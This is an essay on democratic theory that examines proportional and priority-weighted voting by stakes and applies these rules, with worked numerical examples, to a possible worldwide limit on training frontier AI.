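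This conclusion goes too far. The theorem requires no such knowledge as long as people vote for what is best for them. The disadvantaged man does not, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a person's interests depend largely on their own view of what matters, so some votes that look mistaken to an outsider may not be. The danger in the example is still real, because priority weights amplify the mistakes of badly off voters along with their sound judgements.

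The other objection is that priority weights override people's autonomy. People disagree about what justice requires, and Angell and Huseby think a democracy should settle such disagreements by including everyone in the decision. Priority weights settle part of the disagreement before anyone votes. Even those who favour priority for the worse off have had no chance to help choose it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey might respond that their ideal is for societies that already agree about justice, but Angell and Huseby answer that such a society would have little left to vote on.

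People could instead vote on how much priority to give, but that vote would need weights of its own, and no voting rule can escape this problem entirely. Counting only the size of each effect amounts to setting f(I) = I in the theorem's formula, so a unit of interest counts the same whoever gains or loses it. If people vote for what is best for them, the option with the larger plain total then wins, as a utilitarian would want. Angell and Huseby justify their rule by autonomy, not totals, but it treats a rich person's gain as equal to a poor person's gain of the same size, and nobody has voted on that either. Their rule has the advantage of leaving no degree of priority to argue over.

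### How much priority reverses the weights

Angell and Huseby object that being badly off is different from being strongly affected. Their objection rests partly on the claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule would always give two equally well-off people equal weight, even if a decision affected one of them hugely and the other hardly at all. They reach this conclusion by defining a person's stake as the gap between how well off they are and how well off justice requires them to be, so the stake doesn't depend on how the decision affects them.

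In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, by contrast, a person's weight is the difference that the decision makes to f(I), a function of the person's interests. Suppose two people both start at 100 and a decision would lower one to 64 and the other to 98.01. If f is the square root, their weights are 10 − 8 = 2 and 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so the person with more to lose gets twenty times as many votes. Any function that rises with a person's interests would also give that person more votes, because the larger fall includes the whole of the smaller one.

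The same reasoning applies to a related case, in which A has a great deal at stake and is as well off as justice requires, while B is slightly worse off and hardly affected. Angell and Huseby think B would get the larger weight. But if A would fall from 100 to 64 and B from 90 to 89, B's loss lies entirely within the range of A's, so no increasing function could give B more votes than A.

Two equally well-off people can get equal votes for unequal changes if one would gain and the other would lose. With the square root, someone at 4 who could rise to 9 has the same weight as someone at 4 who could fall to 1. The size of the change still matters, but each unit lost counts for more than each unit gained because a loss leaves the person worse off.

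The objection has more force when one person is much worse off than the other. Suppose a decision would lower A from 100 to 64, a loss of 36 units, and raise B from 4 to 6.25, a gain of only 2.25. The table shows their weights under four versions of f, from no priority at the top to strong priority at the bottom. The weights are comparable only within a row, since each function uses a different scale.

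| f(I) | A's weight | B's weight | Who has more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 36 | 2.25 | A, by 16 to 1 |
| √I | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | A, by 4 to 1 |
| log I | log(100/64) | log(6.25/4) | Neither |
| −1/I | 1/64 − 1/100 = 0.005625 | 1/4 − 1/6.25 = 0.09 | B, by 16 to 1 |

A and B tie under the logarithm because it depends on ratios, and 100/64 and 6.25/4 are both 1.5625. Under −1/I, which rises towards zero as a person becomes better off, B gets sixteen times as many votes as A, even though B's change is one sixteenth as large.

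Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow any finite degree of priority. If the priority is strong enough, even a tiny improvement for B can outweigh A's large loss. Angell and Huseby can fairly say that votes then no longer follow how strongly the decision affects people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can reply that they want votes to follow the social value of each change rather than its size. Angell and Huseby concede that it is coherent to define stakes by a theory of justice. They object to this definition as a reading of the all-affected principle, but acknowledge that Brighouse and Fleurbaey never offered it as one.

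The remaining disagreement is about whether a voting rule should serve justice as well as democracy. Bengtson (2020) notes in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* that those who want to keep the two apart could measure stakes by self-interest alone, with no extra weight for the worse off. Even then, someone would have to decide how much a given sum matters to a poor person's life compared with a rich person's. A hundred dollars usually does more for someone who has little, so poor people could get more votes per dollar at stake even without that extra weight.

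### More votes for people with less power

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero also wants to give disadvantaged people more voting power, but because they have less influence outside voting, regardless of how much a decision affects them. In *Power Inversion Democracy*, he notes that some people can also influence politics by funding campaigns, reaching a large following or shaping what others believe. He would score everyone on their economic, social and epistemic power (influence over what people know and believe), and give the weakest votes to those with the highest scores.

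In his simplest model, a country ranks 100 million voters by power and divides them into 100 groups of a million. Each person in the most powerful group gets a vote of strength 1, each person in the next group a vote of strength 2, and so on up to 100 for the least powerful. The million people at the bottom would have as much voting strength as roughly the top 13.6 million put together. (Guerrero gives a slightly higher figure, 14.1 million.)

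Guerrero argues that his system would bring people closer to equal political power than equal votes do. Politicians would have to court those who most need public services, rather than those who can buy their own health care and safety. He also thinks people would choose this system if they did not know what position they would occupy in society. It would protect them if they ended up at the bottom of an unequal society, and in an equal society everyone would have about the same vote.

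The simple model would not achieve the last part. It ranks people and divides the ranking into equal groups, so the bottom group would get a hundred times the votes of the top group even if their power differed only slightly. Guerrero recognises that the scores must depend on how much inequality there is.

Critics may also worry that the least powerful voters are often the least educated. Guerrero answers that people don't need a degree in economics to notice whether their housing or health care is improving, and that well-informed voters are often more partisan and closed-minded. He also expects politicians to try harder to inform the least powerful voters once those voters decide elections.

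Guerrero's proposal is close to an idea that Brighouse and Fleurbaey found attractive but impractical, giving fewer votes to people with a lot of informal influence. But they wanted each person's total power to match their stake, whereas Guerrero wants everyone's total power to be equal. Under his system, a powerless person would still get a strong vote on a decision that barely affects them. This difference matters little in a general election, where nearly everyone has a lot at stake, but it matters more in a vote on a single issue.

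### A rich state and a poor state facing the same limit

Suppose a rich state and a poor state of equal population each cast votes for their people on a frontier AI limit. The limit would slow growth in the rich state and lower its typical resident from 100 to 64. It would spare the poor state some harm and raise its typical resident from 4 to 6.25. These are the same numbers as before.

Under Independent Proportionality, the rich state gets sixteen times as many votes and defeats the limit, unless Angell and Huseby's concern for people with little autonomy shifts some weight to the poor state. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule, the result depends on how much priority the worse off get. The rich state still wins by 4 to 1 with the square root, the two tie with the logarithm, and the poor state wins by 16 to 1 with −1/I. Anyone who supports this rule because it should help poor countries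 therefore has to specify how much priority it should give them.

The comparison changes if the limit would leave a resident of each state 3 units worse off. Independent Proportionality then gives both states the same number of votes. With the square root, the poor state gets about 6.6 times as many, because a fall from 4 to 1 counts for much more than a fall from 100 to 97. Both states would now vote against the limit. Priority for the worse off gives poor states more say, but it does not make them more likely to support a limit. Pakistan's foreign minister worried that slowing AI could become a form of gatekeeping, and a government that shares his view could use its extra votes to block a pause.

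If everyone had the same total number of votes, the two populations would have equal voting power overall, but not necessarily over AI. If people in the rich state used a tenth of their votes on the limit, while people in the poor state could spare only a twentieth because foreign trade and lending rules also harm them, the rich state would have twice as many votes on it. Goodin and Tanasoca's ideal of equal power over the world would favour the poor state, since citizens of the rich state already influence the world through their own elections. Without a measure of that influence, nobody can tell which effect would be larger.

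Guerrero writes about voters within one political community. If his idea were extended to states, a poor state would get more votes than a rich one, regardless of how much either had at stake. The Democratic Republic of Congo has some bargaining power because chipmakers need its cobalt, so it would get fewer votes than an equally poor state without such minerals, even if a limit on AI affected its people as much as anyone.

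## Objections to weighting votes at all

Most of the rival rules assume that being affected by a decision gives a person some claim to vote on it. In some well-known cases, being affected seems to give no claim at all.

### Affecting people without asking them

In his 1970s book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick described a woman whom four men want to marry. Her choice will greatly affect all four, yet only she has a right to make it. She should take the men's feelings into account, for instance in how she breaks the news, but *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* denies that she owes them any say. The same applies to a person's choice of religion, opinions and occupation, which may matter a good deal to parents and neighbours.

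The case of a woman refusing her suitors is awkward for Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who trace individual rights to matters in which only one person has a stake, because the suitors have a stake too. Suppose the woman has a stake of 10 units in staying single rather than marrying one of them, the man has a stake of 5, and each of his parents has a stake of 3. If votes were proportional to stakes, she would lose by 11 votes to 10 and have to marry him.

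Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that people have a basic interest in running their own lives, so her stake is far greater than 10. She would then outvote the man and his parents, but a large enough group of his friends could still outvote her. A rule can secure her right only by not counting some stakes. The political theorist Mark Warren takes this approach in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024). He counts only people's interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives, and denies that other people's preferences can override these.

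A limit on frontier AI is more like the law of marriage than like the woman's choice of husband. *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024) points out that she was less free than she seems. When Nozick wrote, American law did not allow her to marry another woman. Even if nobody else may choose her husband, the public has a say in what marriage is and who may enter it. A developer who compares its next training run to a choice of husband would still have to explain why the public may not decide which training runs are lawful.

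The comparison also leaves out danger. A rejected suitor keeps everything he had before he proposed, but a patient whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack loses something she already had, because of people she never dealt with. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, discuss a closer parallel from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun to cool the planet, which gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Even if every American approved, people in the stormier countries would have no democratic way to stop him, and in the novel one government sends soldiers. His ownership of the gun would be a poor justification for the harm to them.

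Even if danger gives people a claim to a say and disappointed hope alone does not, a patient waiting for a medicine that AI might discover may still have a claim, depending on who stops the model from being built. If a developer decides not to build it, she is like a rejected suitor, since nobody owed her the medicine. If a government forbids a willing developer to build it, she is more like someone whose wedding a third party has banned. A binding limit always involves a government forbidding something, so people who would lose by it have a claim to a say, as do people who would be in danger without it.

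Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula bases a person's votes only on the difference between how well they would fare under two options, whatever causes that difference. Suppose an accident caused by a company's model would reduce a patient's well-being from 100 to 64, while a pause would cost an investor a fortune and leave him at 64 instead of 100. The formula gives both the same number of votes. One might think that the patient has the stronger claim, but making imposed harm count for more would require a separate weight.

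The philosopher Carl Cohen criticised the idea that being affected by a decision gives a person a right to a say in it, in a 1971 paper titled *Have I a right to a voice in decisions that affect my life?* Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in a footnote that most of his argument is against giving everyone affected equal power, not against giving each of them some power. If they have read him correctly, a person could accept most of Cohen's argument and still want votes to be proportional to stakes.

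The example of the suitors does show that being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a vote on it. It supports leaving private choices to those who make them, probably including a company's choice not to build something. It gives much weaker support for letting a company decide alone to train a model that could endanger strangers.

### What an equal vote expresses

Equal votes may be valuable even when they lead to worse decisions, because everyone can see that they are equal. Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a democratic assembly publicly treats people as equals by giving each an equal say, and that this gives democracy a value apart from the decisions it produces. Stake-weighted votes are harder to see as equal treatment. A woman who learns that she has three votes and her neighbour has seven cannot easily check the calculation.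 She has to trust an official's estimate of how her life would go under two different policies.

Warren finds the argument from equal moral worth to proportional power compelling, but he can't see how stake-weighted votes could ever be legitimate. People in democracies take the equal vote as public recognition of their equal worth, and he expects most of them to see unequal votes as different classes of citizenship. He also worries that the people who mainly pay for services such as schools and hospitals might stop supporting them altogether if they had fewer votes than the people who most need those services.

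Warren may be too pessimistic about public opinion. Participants in the experiment by Dimdins and colleagues preferred weighted votes, although only for an imaginary city. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also take the danger of insult seriously, and refuse to grade ordinary adults by moral competence partly because it would hurt people to be officially ranked below their neighbours. A small stake means only that a decision matters less to someone, not that they are less competent, and the same person may have most of the votes on the next decision.

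Some of Nozick's remarks on self-esteem support this reply. Orchestra players take orders, often capricious ones, from a conductor without feeling inferior. Nozick suggests that being under someone's authority is harder to bear for people who believe it rests on personal superiority. Votes based on stakes would not imply that anyone was superior. But Nozick also thinks that people base their self-esteem on what sets them apart from others. Hardly anyone takes pride in having a vote now that nearly every adult has one, though he allows that people may have done so when many were excluded. If some people had three votes and others seven, the number of votes a person had could become a mark of status.

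Individuals have no equal vote on a worldwide AI limit that weighting could take away. The bodies that might adopt such a limit are made up of states, and one vote per state treats states equally but gives a citizen of Barbados far more weight than a citizen of India. Warren insists that the moral units of a democracy are individuals, not states, so he could hardly defend this as equal respect.

His objection would be stronger if a body published weights per person. Suppose each Kenyan counted for two and each Canadian for one, because the officials thought Kenyans had twice as much at stake. Many Canadians would probably read this as a ranking of nations, whatever the officials intended. People would be more likely to accept the weights if they could follow the calculation, which is a reason to prefer a few crude categories of stake to an exact formula.

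### Should people with unequal stakes vote together?

*Global Democracy* (2019), an Oxford University Press case study for students, argues that an equal vote treats people as equals only if they have roughly equal stakes in the whole set of issues on which they vote. Citizens of a modern state usually meet this condition, since nearly all their basic interests depend on what happens in that state. People electing a world assembly would not meet it, because their stakes differ by country. About 10 to 15% of the economy is tied to world trade in some countries, and nearly 60 to 70% in others.

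Álvarez (2016) attributes the same condition to Christiano, who prefers a fair association of democratic states to a directly elected world body. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano says he wants to find out how far democratic principles can go in a world where states remain central.

Christiano agrees with Brighouse and Fleurbaey that equal votes can be unfair when stakes are very unequal. But while Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that the votes should be unequal too, Christiano concludes that people with such different stakes should not be governed by a common vote, and that their states should reach agreements instead.

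His conclusion works well for matters that countries can mostly settle on their own. It works less well for frontier AI, because without a common decision, the developers and the governments in Washington and Beijing decide for everyone. An agreement among states could be an improvement, but states have very unequal bargaining power, and those with no leading developers might have little to offer in exchange for a limit.

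Stakes in AI may also be less unequal than stakes in trade. If the main danger is that advanced AI could kill everyone, people have about as equal a stake in preventing it as they can have in anything. Christiano, Brighouse and Fleurbaey could then all accept one person, one vote. If the main effects are on jobs, exports and computer security, stakes probably differ a great deal between countries. Like a water board, a body that dealt only with AI would have no other issues on which those differences could balance out.

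The Oxford University Press case study raises the further worry that regional blocs would form in a world assembly and some would lose every vote. Weighting votes by stakes would help a bloc only on decisions in which it had more at stake than the others. A region with a fifth of the total stake in every decision about AI could still lose every time. However, the case study accepts that in a worldwide vote, people who always lose at home could find allies abroad and form a majority with them.

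Weighting votes would not fix voters' lack of information. National voters rely on parties, interest groups and news media to tell them what a decision would mean for them. The case study finds few of these at world level. Even the European Union has no EU-wide mass parties. Without such organisations, a small elite could run a world assembly with few serious checks.

The theorem behind proportional votes assumes that people vote for what is better for them. That assumption is a real problem for a popular vote on AI. Someone who has to choose between two caps on training, with no party or union to explain how either would affect her, might do no better than chance. Governments have staff who can study the question, but many have few AI specialists, and some do not represent their people well.

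### Who is affected before anyone has decided?

Deciding who should vote requires knowing whom the decision will affect, but that depends on what the voters choose. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a cap on training so high that nobody elsewhere would reach it for years. A university in Nairobi has little at stake in the cap, so it gets almost no say. Then the two governments add a ban on exporting advanced chips to other countries. The university now has a great deal at stake, but it had no say in what went on the agenda.

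Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, avoids this circle by including everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Fung and Gray summarise his conclusion as being that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but argues that the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

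Many trace the modern use of the principle to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who had already noticed that it could extend the vote very widely. He repeated a friend's half-serious suggestion that people in Latin America should vote in US elections because the results matter so much to them, and he thought there might be some wisdom in it.

Warren replies that universal inclusion is absurd only if every effect, however slight, entitles a person to an equal vote. It is much less absurd if people's claims grow with their essential interests and they can also exert influence without voting. A farmer in Bolivia could then have a vote on a bus route in Leeds, but its weight would be negligible.

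A worldwide electorate for a frontier AI limit is hardly a problem for the principle. Fung and Gray suggest that some of the consequences that troubled Dahl may be advantages when problems cross borders. The lack of such an electorate today doesn't count against the principle either. When a decision affects many people and no institution answers to them, Warren sees a reason to create one. He gives the Paris climate agreement as a step in this direction.

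Including everyone settles who may vote, but not how many votes each voter gets. Brighouse and Fleurbaey require separate weights for each pair of options, so someone has to list the options before anyone can calculate a weight. Whoever draws up the list could leave out the option that would help a group most, or choose options between which the group has little at stake. A ballot on whether to test models before or after training might give the Nairobi university almost no votes, even if it most needed access to chips.

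One remedy would be to let any government, or any sufficiently large group of people, add an option before the list closes. Officials would calculate the weights only afterwards. This would depart slightly from the proportionality principle, because stakes would not affect who could add options. The number of options would need a limit to keep measuring the stakes manageable.

Opening the agenda may not be enough if others have designed the whole process. *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024) describes how aid organisations tried to include the people they serve through surveys, listening sessions and complaints procedures. These efforts did some good, but some complaints procedures went unused because they required literacy in places where many people could not read or write. A worldwide consultation on AI that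 consisted of a long technical document in English would probably fail in much the same way.

The same chapter criticises the all-affected principle for giving people a say based on how a decision will affect them, while ignoring whether they were shut out of earlier decisions. Under the principle, two countries with equal stakes in a limit would get the same number of votes, even if only one had helped to write the existing rules on chips. Giving the other country more votes to make up for its exclusion would need a separate justification.

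Several contributors to the volume that Fung and Gray edited think the principle should apply to power as well as to explicit decisions. AI companies have such power because they decide which systems to build, how fast to build them and what to tell outsiders. By the time governments vote on a limit, these choices have already ruled out some options and made others harder to carry out. The circularity objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the weights as neutral, though only a weak argument against a worldwide say in an AI limit.

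### Rights and compensation instead of votes

Someone with a great deal to lose may need protection more than extra votes, because she can still be outvoted. Fung and Gray mention a modest use of the all-affected principle, which is to flag possible problems. When a decision damages people's important interests and they have no influence over it, something may be wrong, but the problem may be that they lack a basic right rather than a vote.

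Some options should be ruled out no matter who votes. *Membership within and beyond Borders* argues that it would be unacceptable for a democratic state to take away temporary foreign workers' basic rights, even though many of them might agree to this for a better chance of being admitted. As the chapter puts it, "Desperate people will agree to almost anything." A similar problem could arise if a poor country agreed, for a fee, to host dangerous AI tests that no rich country would allow, and giving its citizens more votes would not make the arrangement fair.

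People affected by a decision often get less than a share in making it. Goodin observes that this is the basic rule in international law and public economics. A factory that pollutes a river may have to pay its neighbours or stop polluting, but it does not usually have to give them votes on its board.

Warren distinguishes equalities from equities to keep votes equal while still responding to unequal stakes. Equalities are rights everyone should have to the same extent, such as the rights to vote, speak and organise. Equities are what people are owed in proportion to their needs. In Canada everyone has the same right to medical treatment, but ideally sick people receive more of it. Institutions can also give affected people an additional voice without changing anyone's vote. Parents can join a school's parent-teacher association, and a health authority in Vancouver sets up groups of patients,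 such as people with complicated diabetes, to help improve its services.

People with equal rights also speak, protest, strike and sue most over what matters most to them, so their influence may depend partly on their stakes without anyone having to measure those stakes. Warren's example is the American civil rights movement. The elected branches of government failed to address civil rights for about a century after the post-Civil War constitutional amendments. Activists eventually brought about change by organising, shaping public opinion and going to court.

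On this approach, different institutions could give people different kinds of influence over AI. A company could give independent evaluators access to its models and publish an assessment of the risks. A national regulator could hold hearings and allow people outside the country to bring complaints. An international body that set a cap would need some kind of vote, since it would have to choose a number. The form of influence should also suit what the institution can do, since a seat on one company's advisory board is of little use to someone who needs a rule that binds every company.

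Brighouse and Fleurbaey can accept much of this. They derive proportional votes from a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. They favor votes because people should represent themselves whenever they can. They also argue that the proportionality principle supports second chambers of parliament and courts that can strike down laws, both of which can protect a minority from a majority with little at stake. They would presumably object only if rights and consultations were meant to replace people's own power over the decision.

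Leaving influence to people's own initiative also has a serious drawback, which Warren acknowledges, in that it favours those with money, education and social standing. Organising people for a widespread or distant benefit is harder than organising them for one that a few people will soon enjoy. Developers can work out what a cap would cost them and hire lobbyists to oppose it. The billions of people who each face a small and uncertain risk have much less reason to organise, even if their combined stake is far larger. Some public agencies deal with a similar imbalance by choosing a nearly random group of citizens to represent the people affected. A body that set AI limits could do the same, though a few hundred people would have to stand in for the whole world.

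Markets offer another kind of influence. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) explores the idea that people can gain power over what affects them by being able to trade voluntarily. Someone who distrusts a chatbot, for example, can stop paying for it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that being able to leave is a good substitute for a say only in large, anonymous groups, and only when the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in much detail. Leaving isn't possible with the gravest risks of AI, because a person who avoids every AI product can still be killed by a weapon that one of them helped to make.

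Compensation also works best for limited harm. A developer whose agents break into another company's computers can pay for the damage. But no company could pay for the losses from a pandemic that its model helped someone start, and no payment could compensate the dead. The prospect of a huge bill might still make developers more careful, but raising the bill beyond what they could pay would add no further incentive. A company worth $1 trillion has the same amount to lose from a disaster that costs $2 trillion as from one that costs $50 trillion.

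A right not to be exposed to reckless danger would apply before the harm occurred, and no majority could vote it away. But people would still have to agree on what counts as reckless. If a new model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and a good chance of speeding up cancer research, some people would call it reckless to train the model and others to wait. A court could rule out the most dangerous projects without settling this disagreement. A cap has to be set at a particular level, and people who agree on everyone's rights may still want different levels because they have different things at stake.

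## What counts as a stake in a limit on frontier AI

A cap on training would affect people differently. One person fears a pandemic that an AI system might help start, another is waiting for a drug, and a third owns shares in a chipmaker. Under the proportionality principle, each person's stake is how much better or worse their life would go under one option than under another. Some stakes that look large are small by this measure.

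### From mortal danger to money invested

The most serious stake is exposure to catastrophe. Its size is how much the limit changes a person's risk, multiplied by what she would lose. If a limit lowers someone's chance of dying in an AI disaster from 3% to 1%, her stake is 2% of the value of the rest of her life.

A limit can also delay or prevent benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could prevent many such deaths. People can also lose options they aren't using. Angell and Huseby think that autonomy depends partly on what someone could do if she changed her plans, so a student in Dhaka who doesn't want to build AI models still loses a little if a limit makes it impossible for her to build them.

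People have a national security stake in a limit that binds their country but not its rival, because it may make them easier to attack. Their country's rank in AI is not a separate stake. Being a year ahead of China matters to someone in Ohio only through what it brings, such as safety, higher wages or better terms of trade. An official who counted those benefits and then added something for the rank itself would be counting them twice.

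Complying with a limit also costs money, because developers would have to pay evaluators, guard their models and wait before selling them. But a company has no welfare of its own, so these costs matter only when they affect shareholders, employees or customers. Adding the company's compliance costs to the fall in its share price and the losses of the pension funds that own the shares would count the same loss three times.

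Money invested is the easiest stake to misjudge, because "stake" also means a share in a business. An investor with $1 billion who loses $10 million can live as before, while a data-centre technician who loses a $40,000-a-year job may have to move house.

People who own no property can have the most at stake. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, take an example from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city proposed taller buildings to provide more affordable housing. They imagine that 10% of residents are renters who might otherwise lose their homes and would each gain 100 units, while 90% are homeowners who would each lose 1 unit. The homeowners would win an equal vote by nine to one, but the renters would win by more than ten to one if votes were in proportion to stakes.

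### If the danger is everyone's death

Suppose a limit matters only because it makes human extinction less likely. Nobody could escape extinction by being rich or living in a country without AI companies, and everyone would lose all they have. If that makes everyone's stake about the same, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle gives everyone about the same number of votes.

The result would be close to one person, one vote among more than eight billion people. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, would have about 4% of the votes, and India and China together would have about a third. This would be very different from both the present arrangement and one vote per state.

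The equality depends on treating death as about equally bad for everyone. In the earlier example, a typical resident of the rich state was at 100 and a typical resident of the poor state was at 4. If death counts as zero, the rich resident has 25 times as much to lose. Taking square roots to give priority to the worse off reduces the stakes to 10 and 2, but the rich resident still gets five times as many votes. Priority of this kind can't produce equal votes, because the person with the better life always has more to lose. Equal votes also require the judgement that one person's survival matters as much as another's, which is how rescue services already work.

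Smaller disasters would affect people less equally. A pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people where there are few hospitals, and a cyberattack on banks would do the most harm where people no longer use cash.

### Age and health

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would mean living for about another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

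(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, without improving their quality, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. Bostrom also notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so adding up expected years exaggerates the risk many would accept.

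On his assumptions, age hardly matters in a choice between launching now and never launching. At a 20% risk of extinction, launching gives both a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old 1,120 more years of life on average. The younger, who would otherwise have 60 years left, gains 1,060 years, and the older, who would otherwise have 8, gains 1,112. If votes were weighted by these gains, the two would have nearly equal votes, and both would vote against a permanent ban.

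The 20-year-old and the 80-year-old have opposing interests in a temporary pause. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and that the 20-year-old has a 99% chance of surviving it and the 80-year-old a 40% chance. The pause then raises the younger person's chance of reaching the long life from 80% to about 89% and lowers the older person's from 80% to 36%. The 80-year-old stands to lose almost five times as much as the 20-year-old stands to gain, so under the proportionality principle one 80-year-old would outvote four 20-year-olds.

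The 80-year-old and the 20-year-old could agree on a shorter pause. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a highly capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before releasing it. If one year of waiting halved the risk, and the 80-year-old had a 94% chance of surviving that year, her chance of reaching the long life would rise from 80% to about 85%. She and the 20-year-old would both vote for the delay. A release test could therefore suit old people much better than a long pause in training.

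None of this holds if AI doesn't lengthen lives. In that case, the 20-year-old has 60 years to lose in a catastrophe and the 80-year-old has only 8, so allocating votes by years instead of lives would give the younger person 7.5 times as many votes.

If the worse off get priority, it matters whether the old or the young are worse off. If having few years left is a misfortune, the old get extra weight. Comparing total length of life also tends to favour older people in rich countries, because the young can expect to live longer thanks to decades of medical progress. But if a life is complete at about seventy and later years add little, the young have more to lose and should get extra weight. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because people over eighty seem to reject it. In a study of hospital patients of that age, more than two-thirds would give up no more than a month of a year of life for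 excellent health.

Age may affect people's views on a pause less than it affects the arithmetic, because people disagree about the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65 and calls the case for going faster abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Income also changes the stakes. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones made up these numbers to show how the trade-off works.

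He first uses the usual estimates to value a year of an American's life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to run the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and a year of life becomes worth more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

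When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption does a person the same amount of good, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to consume 55 times as much as before. If each doubling does half as much good as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% risk of extinction to become 57% richer. Under either assumption, they should not run the AI at all if the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%.

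Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to take such a gamble. The second of these assumptions can be used to calculate how much more willing. Under it, a year of life scores 7 − 1/c, where c is the person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. Death scores zero. The table applies this formula to three people who could all double their consumption.

| Consumption | Value of a year alive | Gain from doubling consumption | Highest extinction risk worth taking to double it | Money value of a year of life |
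|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 5 | 1 | 16.7% | $50,000 |
| US average | 6 | 0.5 | 7.7% | $240,000 |
| Twice the US average | 6.5 | 0.25 | 3.7% | $1,040,000 |

The three people have similar amounts to lose by dying, but the poorest gains four times as much from growth as the richest. If officials measured stakes by what people would pay, as in the last column, the richest would seem to have about twenty times as much to lose as the poorest, mainly because she can spare the money.

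The formula fails for people much poorer than this. Someone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, gets a negative score, as if she would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less. Jones observes that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, but his formula breaks that condition below about $11,400 a year. The comparison between rich and poor helps show who needs growth more, but nobody should use it to decide how much a poor person's survival is worth.

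Medical progress can matter more than growth. In a fuller version of the model, under the same assumption about consumption, Jones finds that growth of 10% a year instead of 2% justifies a one-off extinction risk of at most 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the maximum justified risk rises to 29%. Without longer lives, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only about 7%. A well-off person's main reason to oppose a pause may therefore be medical progress, while a poor person may care about both medical progress and income.

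### Gross and net stakes

People who stand to lose nearly the same amount from the danger can have very different stakes once they also have something to gain. Suppose the three people in the table must choose between a ban and an AI that would double their consumption but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. From poorest to richest, their losses from the danger alone are 0.6, 0.65 and 0.675 units, which would justify almost equal votes. After subtracting these losses from the gains in the table, the poorest is 0.4 better off with the AI, the average consumer is 0.15 worse off, and the richest is 0.425 worse off. The average consumer therefore has the smallest stake and gets less than half as many votes as either of the others.

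These last figures are net stakes, which are each person's gains minus her losses. A gross stake is the sum of the two. Suppose a limit would spare Amina 10 units of risk but lose her 9 units of growth, and would spare Ben 3 units of risk with no loss. Amina's net stake is 1 and her gross stake is 19, while Ben's stake is 3 on either measure. Weighting votes by net stake gives Ben three times as many as Amina, but weighting them by gross stake gives Amina more than six times as many as Ben.

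Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula uses net stakes, and their theorem requires them. Suppose only two people vote: Amina, who votes for the limit, and Carla, who votes against it because she would lose 3 units and gain nothing. With gross weights, Amina wins by 19 to 3, and the two are 2 units worse off in total. With net weights, Carla wins by 3 to 1 and they avoid that loss.

Amina might still object that she gets only one vote on a decision that would transform her life. Angell and Huseby, who defend weighted votes, give her some support because they value control over one's life and count how many of a person's interests a decision affects. But she is nearly indifferent between the two results, while Ben and Carla are not. With 19 votes, she could impose a serious loss on someone else for a small gain.

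Her objection is much stronger if officials have misjudged her. Suppose she knows whether her net stake is a gain of 5 or a loss of 3, while officials know only that the two are equally likely. They should give her about four votes, the average of the two possible sizes of her stake. If they let gains and losses cancel first, they would get an average gain of 1 and wrongly give her one vote. One vote is right if she knows no more than they do.

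Amina also has more at stake in how a limit works than in whether there is one. If someone proposed a fund to replace the growth she would lose, she would have 9 units at stake in the choice between a limit with the fund and a limit without it, so she would get nine votes on that question. Net weighting is therefore acceptable if people like her can put such options on the ballot. It is much harder to defend in a single yes-or-no vote on a limit that others designed.

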